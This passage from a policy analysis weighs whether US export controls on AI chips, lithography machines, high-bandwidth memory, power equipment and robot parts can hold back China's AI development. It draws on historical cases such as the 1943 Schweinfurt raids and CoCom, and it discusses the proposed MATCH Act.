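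Chips last for years, so the existing stock also matters. Epoch's import records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's computing power. Counting chips gave 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western computing, and counting the work the chips do gave 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits, so the agreement may be luck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 5 million to Google alone.

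Smuggled chips may provide about a third of the computing power in China. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million).

### What Chinese companies report

Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly in computing. By Liang's account, the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions and "far from being able to train" models that large. Liang also attributed the shortage of talent to a lack of chips, because researchers learn less when they can run fewer experiments. Liang had reason to blame hardware when speaking to investors, but leaders at Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two other developers, had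 made similar complaints in January.

The November rule on overseas data centres provides more recent evidence, because it threatened a supply of computing that Chinese companies relied on. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that rented foreign data centres provide about 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected this rented supply to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The domestic alternative is already strained, with SMIC running at 98 per cent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek facing waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans.

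*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer. But its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Alibaba said that chips from its own design unit could already train very large models, though it has a motive to praise them because it plans to list the unit on the stock exchange. Both companies' spending plans are consistent with their statements. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives.

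Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the shipment had about two thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. This seems to contradict the shortage, because a government desperate for computing would presumably have let the chips in.

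Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others are holding out for better American ones or already get them by other routes. Either explanation would mean that Beijing's refusal is a bet on later supply. The refusal is still evidence that Beijing finds the present shortage bearable, and estimates of how much a denied chip harms China should account for that. Beijing also caused part of the shortage itself, so American controls are not responsible for all of it.

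### What spare electricity is worth

Worse chips need more power for the same work. A country with only one gigawatt to spare could run about 480,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as Horinger's, or 1.2 million with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Under chip denial, a country short of electricity would therefore get fewer chips and could run fewer of those it got.

China avoids the second loss. At Horinger's power use per chip, Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw less than 2 gigawatts. Even 6 million Ascend chips in 2027 would need only about 11 gigawatts, if each drew as much as Epoch's projection for the new Horinger building implies. SemiAnalysis points out that engineers with plenty of power can connect more chips instead of focusing on efficiency. Huawei's CloudMatrix does this by connecting 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's system connects 72 in one rack.

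The extra electricity is also cheap. One H100-equivalent at Horinger uses about 18 megawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. That costs about $1,000 a year at $56 a megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some Chinese regions. Epoch puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or roughly $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Five years of electricity would add less than 7 per cent to that capital cost.

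Cheap coal power makes up for the inefficiency of China's chips, but it doesn't ease the chip shortage because it doesn't produce any more high-bandwidth memory. It also lowers only running costs, which are a small part of the total. Most of the money goes on chips and buildings. These limits weaken the argument, sometimes made by people who doubt the controls, that cheap power will let China's inferior chips compete.

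In the earlier formula's terms, China's surplus of electricity is well above that of the example country, which had four times as much of the complement as it could use. Halving China's chips would therefore cut the computing it could do by nearly half. Electricity is short in some places, such as Hong Kong, which couldn't power its H200s, but a company can build its next data centre elsewhere, such as in Inner Mongolia.

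The American position is less clear. Goujon and colleagues call electricity supply and transmission the core constraint on AI data centres outside China, and they expect queues for grid connections, equipment backlogs and slow permits to limit new American supply through 2030. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that a country's lead will erode if it cannot deliver gigawatts of power, however many chips it has.

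A chip that goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one is therefore worth less while it waits for a grid connection, though it is hard to tell how much less. Rostoum also reports that TSMC's capacity remains tight, which suggests that buyers are still finding power for all the chips it makes.

### Power equipment as a target

To limit China's computing through electricity, a government would have to withhold something China needs to generate or deliver power. Gas turbines are the closest candidate. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines, and China has long depended on these companies for its biggest machines or their designs. But gas provides only a few per cent of China's electricity. The spare capacity in Rhodium's estimate is largely coal-fired, and China makes its own boilers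 and steam turbines for coal plants.

There is even less to withhold when it comes to the other equipment. China makes and exports large transformers, though it has bought some specialised parts abroad, such as the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage under load. It leads the world in grid batteries and in inverters, which convert the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that grids carry. Goujon and colleagues give China a score of 2.7 for battery materials and the whole G7+ a score of 0.4.

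The United States depends on China for electrical equipment more than China depends on the United States. Feith told the Senate that hardware in American data centres, including inverters and transformers, often comes from China, and warned that someone could tamper with it remotely. That risk is a reason to restrict imports, as the American ban on foreign inverters does, but export controls can't address it.

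The United States has used export controls on one kind of power equipment, nuclear reactors. The Department of Energy tightened its limits on nuclear technology for China in 2018, and the Commerce Department suspended some licences for reactor equipment in 2025 during a trade dispute. China, which makes most of its reactor parts itself, kept building reactors. Reactors provide only about 5% of its electricity, so even successful controls would have had little effect on its data centres.

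This equipment could instead help ease shortages in the United States. In 2025 American buyers commonly waited two to four years for a large transformer, and makers of large gas turbines had already sold most of their output for the next several years. Sending a turbine to Texas instead of Guangdong would help American computing more than it would hurt Chinese computing. But China buys too few turbines for redirecting them to add much to the American supply, so increasing production would help more. Goujon and colleagues note that Japanese and South Korean manufacturers are already preparing to expand.

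### Whether chips are still the scarce input

Feith accepts that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources, but expects computing power to decide the competition because advanced AI benefits from scale. A company with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith sees Chinese executives' complaints and the smugglers' efforts as signs that the controls are working. This is a good argument, because buyers wouldn't pay smugglers extra for chips they could easily get elsewhere.

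Feith also answers the objection that controls only push China into making its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and electric cars without comparable American controls, so controls aren't needed to explain its drive for self-reliance. It remains far behind in advanced chips, where the controls are strict. The comparison is suggestive, but advanced chips are much harder to make than solar panels, and China might be behind even without the controls.

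Some supporters of the controls overstate the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold rise would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 production. The paper's estimate of the effect of relaxing the controls is more useful. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the sale would also have roughly doubled the computing power China already had.

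Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that chips are no longer the chokepoint Washington treats them as. It gives three reasons: smugglers get around the rules, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and the gains from AI increasingly go to whoever uses it most widely.

Smuggling is the weakest of these. It may have supplied a third of China's computing power, a serious enforcement failure, but the United States still has about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch's import figures.

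Better algorithms are a stronger reason, but they narrow the gap only while the other side doesn't have them, because a more efficient method multiplies the work of every chip that uses it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reports that a new technique in its Kimi K3 model makes training about 25 per cent more efficient. Chinese laboratories would need about nine such gains, compounded, to close a sevenfold gap, with American companies matching none of them. Moonshot published its technique, so American companies can use it too. Copying the outputs of American models, known as distillation, probably helps China more, because only developers that are behind can benefit from it.

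The third reason is the most persuasive. Much of the everyday value of AI may come from small models that are good enough, and Tencent's remark about running its cloud on a limited number of domestic chips is direct evidence that China can run such models. The Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027. Goujon and colleagues doubt that small models will be enough, because agents doing long, many-step tasks need large data centres. If they are right, wide use will make China's shortage worse. Tencent's experience so far covers only current demand for its own services, which is much smaller than the demand that wide use would create.

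Chatham House would keep the controls and add limits on how much computing anyone can use to train powerful models, restrictions on what people can ask those models to do, and checks on who rents access through the cloud. Two of these still work by restricting computing, which makes little sense if computing no longer matters much. The November rule has since introduced part of the cloud checks.

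Other sceptics argue that effort spent on controlling chip production is largely wasted, whether AI changes the world quickly or slowly. If the change comes within two or three years, a chip factory begun today will open too late to matter. If it takes decades, China will learn to make good chips, models will spread everywhere, and whoever uses them best will win.

The reply is that this argument leaves out the years in between. A control on finished chips can affect a rival's AI within a year or two, and a control on chipmaking machines within about five. Both could take effect in time to matter if the important changes come between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s. Even if the rival's model is just as good, the side with more chips can run more AI labour. Sceptics are right that a ban works like a tax, since chips still leak to whoever pays enough, but a tax that leaves the buyer with a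 seventh of the other side's computing is heavy.

The timing argument is stronger for the 2030s than for now. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of Huawei's system, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030, because by then China might have mastered the most advanced lithography and American companies might have hit power limits that China doesn't face. Epoch also doesn't expect China to produce its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until it does, most of the 280 gigawatts will have no AI chips to run.

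## How to tell whether an input can be denied to a rival

Large gas turbines are scarce all over the world, but a ban on selling them to China would do little, because China can run its data centres on coal. An input can hold back AI projects everywhere and yet be a poor target for an export control. A good target meets most of these conditions:

1. The rival lacks the input and can't make enough of it.
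2. One country or coalition supplies nearly all of it.
3. Substitutes are poor.
4. The rival's stocks and the second-hand market are small.
5. Building a replacement industry takes years.
6. Suppliers can tell when a buyer diverts the input to the rival.
7. Suppliers can bear the lost sales, and their governments can bear the likely retaliation.

A control is pointless if the rival already makes the input, can buy it elsewhere or can use a substitute. A stockpile delays the shortage, or prevents it if the supply lasts until the rival has built its own industry. A rival that holds two years' supply and needs five years to build that industry will be short for three years. Smuggling eases a shortage but doesn't end it.

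### Hubs and supplier shares

In a 2019 article, "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained what gives a state the power to withhold. Networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because people gain by connecting where others already connect. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and can shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments, has been used in both ways. American officials used its records to trace terrorist money after September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under Western pressure.

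ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is a hub in the same sense. The United States has some authority over it because the light sources in its machines come from a subsidiary in California, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that contain American parts or technology. The machines also need regular servicing, so ASML generally knows where they are. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) points out that the theory leaves out politics inside the target country, which help determine whether it gives in or starts building its own machines.

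The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace this power to a dominant country's ability to coordinate threats across many relationships at once. A company might manage without one American supplier but not without all of them. Their later paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, adds that power rises disproportionately as the dominant country nears control of an input's entire supply.

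The result has a simple form if a CES function combines the suppliers. Let ω be the coalition's share of what the buyer spends on the input, and b the input's share of the buyer's total costs. Let ε, which must be above one, be the elasticity of substitution between the coalition's version and everyone else's. (This differs from the earlier σ, which measured how easily chips replace a different input, such as a laboratory.) If the coalition stops selling, a buyer with a fixed budget keeps this fraction of its output:

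(1 − ω)^(b/(ε − 1))

The table gives the loss for an input that makes up a tenth of the buyer's costs.

| Coalition's share of supply | Loss if other versions are poor substitutes (ε = 2) | Loss if they are good substitutes (ε = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 21% | 6% |
| 99% | 37% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When ε is 2, cutting the coalition's share from 99 to 90 per cent saves the buyer 16 percentage points of output, while cutting it from 50 to 41 per cent saves less than two. A rival therefore gains most from its first small source of independent supply, even a mediocre one, and a coalition loses most of its power when a single member defects. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up world trade.

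*International Power* (2025), a working paper on economic coercion, has a similar rule. A country's leverage grows with its share of the target's imports and shrinks as the target can switch more easily. Leverage also depends on how much each side needs the other, because the target can threaten to retaliate.

The formula has two weaknesses for judging export controls. It assumes that the buyer can always use a little less of the input and a little more of everything else, but a chip factory can't make chips without lithography machines. It also leaves out the time a buyer needs to adapt. In 1943 Allied planners chose a target that seemed to meet the conditions well, but they misjudged how quickly the enemy could adapt.

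### The ball-bearing raids of 1943

In December 1942 the US Army Air Forces set up the Committee of Operations Analysts to decide which German industries to bomb. In its March 1943 report, the committee ranked ball bearings near the top. Almost every engine, vehicle and gun mounting needed them, and about half of Germany's output came from a few factories in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. The committee expected the specialised machines there to be hard to replace, so it seemed that a few hundred bombers could cripple the whole war economy.

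American bombers attacked the bearing plants at Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. In September the plants made 35 per cent of what they had made before. A second raid on 14 October did more damage, but the Americans lost about 60 bombers because no fighter could yet escort them that far, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that Germany had lost 67 per cent of its bearing production in the October raid.

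German weapons output still kept rising until July 1944. Speer appointed a commissioner for bearings and gave him priority for workers and materials. The bombs had brought down roofs and walls but spared many of the machine tools, which workers moved to smaller sites around the country. Engineers found that designers had used more ball bearings than necessary, and substituted simpler types where those would do. Manufacturers drew on stocks that turned out to be substantial. Sweden and Switzerland also sold Germany some bearings, until the Allies pressed the Swedish manufacturer SKF to cut its deliveries in 1944. By that autumn German bearing production had returned to its old level.

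After the Second World War, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, examined the German bearing industry's records and questioned the people who had run it. It accepted that Germany could not have fought without bearings, but found no evidence that the raids on the industry had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

Speer thought the Allies had stopped too soon, and that raids repeated at short intervals would have halted arms production within four months. He could not test this, but the timing gives it some support, since Germany did much of its adapting during the four-month lull in the raids.

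In a 1962 article on how the Allies had picked their targets, the economist Mancur Olson argued that the damage from losing an input depends on the resources needed to replace it or use less of it, not on whether it is indispensable. Germany could make bearings elsewhere or use fewer of them. Because the industry was small, a government that put it first could rebuild it without taking much from the rest of the economy. Olson made the same argument about Britain in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). Britain imported much of its food but got through wartime blockades by ploughing up pasture and feeding people grain that would have gone to animals.

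Olson's argument is compatible with the idea of weak links, which implies that losing a small input can stop everything, because the two can be true at different times. A factory that runs out of bearings stops at once, but a year later it has a new design or a new supplier. Denying an input does lasting harm only if the rival runs short before it adapts and adapting is slow or expensive. Germany's loss of synthetic fuel in 1944 met both conditions. The plants were too large to scatter among workshops, aircraft had no other fuel, and bombers kept attacking them. According to the Survey, the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

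Export controls can be harder to recover from than bombing, but they also have weaknesses that bombing does not. Germany already had bearing engineers, designs and most of its machines, so it only had to repair an industry. A control can keep out something the rival has never managed to build, which makes Olson's kind of recovery much slower. But a control leaves equipment already in the country running, while a bomb destroys it. Controls also tend to follow months of public argument, which gives the rival time to stock up. And a trade ban fails if another supplier decides to sell, whereas a country can resume bombing without anyone else's agreement.

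### What CoCom achieved

The longest trial of such a ban was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that applies CoCom's history to China, finds that the controls plausibly helped preserve the Western lead but can't separate their effect from the effect of the Soviet economy's failings. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard account of Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on the Soviet military.

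Estimates in years are less reliable. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, said in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated from KGB documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, even if they cover slightly different technologies, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls.

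By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB agents abroad trying to get round the rules by stealing technology. CoCom's own members also undermined the system by asking for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. Meanwhile the list of forbidden goods grew. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers, although anyone could buy one in a shop.

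In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, and NATO found the submarines much harder to track. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell to the Soviets but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. A coalition that controls nearly all of the supply loses that control in this way, when some members sell because others already do. American analysts noticed the new propellers only in 1987. Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale may have mattered less than angry members of Congress believed.

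Smugglers need to get only a few machine tools through, because each one works for decades, but they have to get more memory chips through for every batch of processors. A control on a durable machine therefore works only if it catches nearly every sale, unless the machine needs parts and servicing that only the original supplier can provide.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China will be a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Soviet factories were bad at using the equipment they obtained. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. Chinese companies learn from foreign equipment and improve on it, and America's allies trade far more with China than they ever did with the Soviet bloc. This is a strong argument about controls in general, but it applies less to the most advanced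 lithography. The coalition has tighter control there than CoCom ever had over machine tools, because ASML has no competitors for its best machines, while Toshiba had French ones.

### Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory

ASML's newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength prints the finest circuits. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, print through a film of water. Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of DUV machines. They can make advanced chips with these machines by exposing the same layer several times (multi-patterning), though this costs more and causes more defects.

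The table compares these inputs with the ball bearings of 1943.

| Condition | German ball bearings, 1943 | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | High-bandwidth memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival can't make enough | No, it made most of its own | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| One coalition supplies it | No, neutral countries sold some | Yes, one company | Yes, Dutch and Japanese companies | Yes, South Korean and American companies |
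| Substitutes are poor | No | Partly, because of multi-patterning | Yes, for advanced chips | Partly, because slower memory works |
| Stocks are small | No | Yes | No | Yes, but only recently |
| Replacement takes years | No, about one | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Suppliers can detect diversion | Does not apply | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |
| Costs are bearable | Only with fighter escorts | Yes | Disputed | Probably |

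EUV machines come closest to an ideal target for export controls. Each one is the size of a bus and depends on ASML's engineers, so a buyer could hardly hide it. ASML had never sold one to China, so it had no existing sales there to lose. Developing a substitute is also slow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

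Older equipment is harder to deny to a rival that has already stockpiled it. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the three largest American chip toolmakers' sales had grown faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, even as the controls tightened. The most likely explanation is that Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected stricter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought, so some of the machines were probably not yet installed.

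A late control can take years to have much effect, because the rival can stockpile first. The United States left high-bandwidth memory uncontrolled until December 2024, more than two years after the first broad rule on AI chips, and Chinese companies used those years to buy huge quantities. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the 2026 Huawei chips that use this kind of memory still contain old Samsung stock. That stock is now almost gone, so the control, which would have looked like a failure if judged by its first two years, will be much more painful in 2027 than it was in 2025.

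Substitutes also weaken the export control on memory, since Huawei fits about half of its 2026 chips with slower memory. Memory is small and easy to hide, so some smuggling will continue. The cost to sellers is modest, because the South Korean makers can sell the same memory to Nvidia and other foreign chip designers.

### The MATCH Act

American controls on chipmaking tools have long been stricter than those of the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) aims to close that gap. Its sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools they cannot build, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies' equipment. FDD Action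 (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, blames the gap between allied rules for letting China import so many DUV machines.

The bill has changed several times. The original named five Chinese chip companies and would have banned sales of immersion lithography tools and of cryogenic etching tools, which carve features into very cold wafers. Its sponsors later dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) wrote some of the conditions for a good target into the bill's definitions. A tool or component counts as a chokepoint if officials find that no country of concern produces it in high volume with comparable capabilities. The definition also covers several categories of equipment on the existing American control list, whether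 or not China can make them. Officials would review the list of chokepoints every year, so a tool outside those categories could be removed once China produced a comparable one in high volume.

Baumgartner's version also covers components, such as light sources, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer still. It treats Chinese toolmakers' factories as restricted sites, so the toolmakers would lose foreign parts too. Servicing would also need a licence. The coalition can't take back the machines already in China, but they gradually stop working well without the manufacturer's help, so it could slow production on them by restricting repairs.

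That version gave allies 240 days and expired after five years. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the current version restores the 150-day deadline and that negotiators chose the servicing licence over an outright ban. If the expiry date survives, the Act would lapse around the end of 2031. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030, so Congress might have to renew the controls just as China is close to making them unnecessary.

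On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

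The weak point is that controls hurt sellers and their governments, mostly in allied countries. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that rules reaching outside American territory were "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch parliament has written to Congress to object, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). China has denounced the bills too, and its strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals.

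Washington tried this kind of pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration banned European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. The American position is stronger this time because ASML can't build its machines without parts from California. But a company that has suffered once from that dependence has a reason to redesign its machines without American parts, and if it succeeds, Washington will have less power over it.

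### Why these controls still work through chips

Controls on chipmaking tools and memory reduce the number of chips China can make, so they affect its AI work in the same way as a ban on buying chips. If a shortage of robots or laboratories already limits what those chips can do, cutting SMIC's output by a given number of chips hurts China no more than cutting Nvidia's shipments by the same number. The losses in the earlier worked example would be the same whether the cut in chips came from the lack of an export licence or of a lithography machine.

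Controls on chipmaking tools and memory are still useful to anyone who supports the chip controls, because they block China's main way around those controls, which is to make its own chips. They don't help if chips are the wrong input to target. A government worried about that would have to look at other inputs, such as robot parts or laboratory instruments, and ask whether they meet the same conditions.

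Controls on chipmaking machines take several years to have their full effect, and a rival short of robots will spend those years building more robots. By the time the controls reduce its chip supply, chips may have become its bottleneck again. Controlling the machines can therefore be more useful than a chip ban that takes effect now, but it can be less useful if the rival learns to make the machines first.

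The rule that these controls work only through AI chips may have a small exception. A ban on sending immersion lithography machines anywhere in China would also affect factories that make less advanced processors, including some used in cars and industrial machines. The effect would probably be slow because China already has so many of these machines.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML profits from those sales, but others with less at stake agree. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Huawei, which American controls were supposed to cripple. The company recovered by designing more of its own technology and now has its own operating system, which it might never have developed if it could still have used Google's.

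The standard reply is that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls. CSIS traces the policy to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools, including Chinese immersion lithography before 2025 and Chinese EUV before 2030. Both plans predate the first of the modern American controls, which targeted the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018.

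The pattern across industries fits this reply. A 2024 review by Bernstein, an investment research firm, found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of making a product predicted China's progress better than the strictness of US controls on it. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021.

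The controls may still have affected China's efforts. CSIS reports that the ZTE case made a great impression on Chinese leaders. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including some of its suppliers' staff, to work full time on removing American technology from its factories. According to CSIS, the controls strengthened China's wish to replace foreign tools, but the later controls reduced its ability to do so by cutting off foreign parts and expertise. The research figures can't separate these two effects, and they leave out Huawei's own toolmaking companies, which publish nothing.

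Controls also give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to struggle with an inferior local one, and toolmakers improve largely by working with demanding customers. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied between 10 and 15 per cent of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought, nearly all of it for older kinds of chip. That was enough for them to expand in etching and cleaning, where Chinese tools were already usable. This objection to controls is much weaker for EUV lithography, because there was no Chinese product for captive customers to buy.

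The YMTC case is awkward for both sides, because fear of future controls was enough to start the company's campaign before any significant American control applied to it. The long public argument over the MATCH Act has probably already prompted much of the substitution that critics expect the Act itself to cause. Dropping the bill now would not undo that substitution, and would leave Chinese toolmakers free to keep buying the foreign components they still need.

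## Robots and their components

Export controls on robots would work against China only if China lacked robots or couldn't build them without foreign help. It has more robots than any other country but still buys some of the parts abroad, and the only serious candidates for control are a few of those parts.

### Who has the robots

Most industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In 2024 they installed 295,000, which was also more than the rest of the world combined.

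| | Installed in 2025 | In use in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | 2,027,000 |
| United States | 38,500 | 393,700 |
| Japan | 36,200 | about 450,000 |
| World | 600,000 | about 4.6 million |

South Korea installed 30,000 robots in 2025, and Germany installed fewer than 25,000. The figure for China's robot stock comes from China Daily (2025), and the American one comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). The Japanese figure is an estimate based on the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), which puts China's stock at about 4.5 times Japan's.

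China therefore has about five times as many robots as the United States and, by the import figures given earlier, about a seventh of the computing power. That is roughly 35 times as many robots per unit of computing. In the earlier worked examples, China would be the country with many machines and few chips, the one that loses most from a chip control.

That ratio exaggerates how well supplied China is, because its manufacturing workforce is so large. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, count 166 robots per 10,000 workers in Chinese factories, against 1,220 in South Korea. American factories also have more robots per worker than Chinese ones, according to *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* by ameliakmichael, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Chinese factories could use many more robots,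 and Xinhua reports in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) that the federation expects the market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029.

The type of robot matters too. Most of China's two million robots are fixed arms that repeat one programmed motion and need little AI. A planning model could reprogram them or schedule them better, but it couldn't use a welding arm to unload a lorry.

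Humanoid robots are closer to what AI labour would need, since one machine could in principle do many jobs. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate of 16,000 sold worldwide, most of them Chinese. They also warn that robot start-ups have reason to inflate their orders.

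Few factories buy humanoid robots, mainly because the robots aren't yet worth the money. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says they are only half as efficient as human workers. They cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The brokerage Guotai Securities estimates that they would be worth buying at 160,000 yuan, assuming that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back in two years. On the same assumptions, a robot that does half a worker's job would be worth 80,000 yuan, or 160,000 yuan if it worked two shifts. Denying China parts would make humanoids more expensive, but for now few factories would buy them even without the controls.

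### What is inside a robot

Each robot joint is driven by an electric motor that spins fast but weakly. A compact gearbox, called a reducer, turns that speed into force. Wrists and small robot arms use harmonic reducers, which have a thin, flexible gear inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the flexible gear, pressing the gear against the ring at two opposite points. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug shifts the gear by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. This design leaves almost no play between the teeth, but it is hard to make because the flexible gear has to bend constantly for years without cracking. Heavier joints use a sturdier type, the rotary vector (RV) reducer.

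An industrial robot arm has six or seven motors and a humanoid has 20 to 30 or more, according to *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (VerWey, 2026). An encoder measures a joint's angle, and a driver board feeds its motor the right current. Where a joint has to push instead of turn, a precision screw converts rotation into linear movement. Force sensors measure how hard the robot is pressing.

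Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, gives the fullest account of who makes these parts, in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025) and *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (2025). The table combines these works with figures from VerWey, MERICS and McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*.

| Part | Leading suppliers | China's position |
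| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker, had 26% of the home market in 2023 |
| RV reducers | Nabtesco (Japan), about 60% of the world market for medium and large joints | Makes many at home, mostly with imported machine tools |
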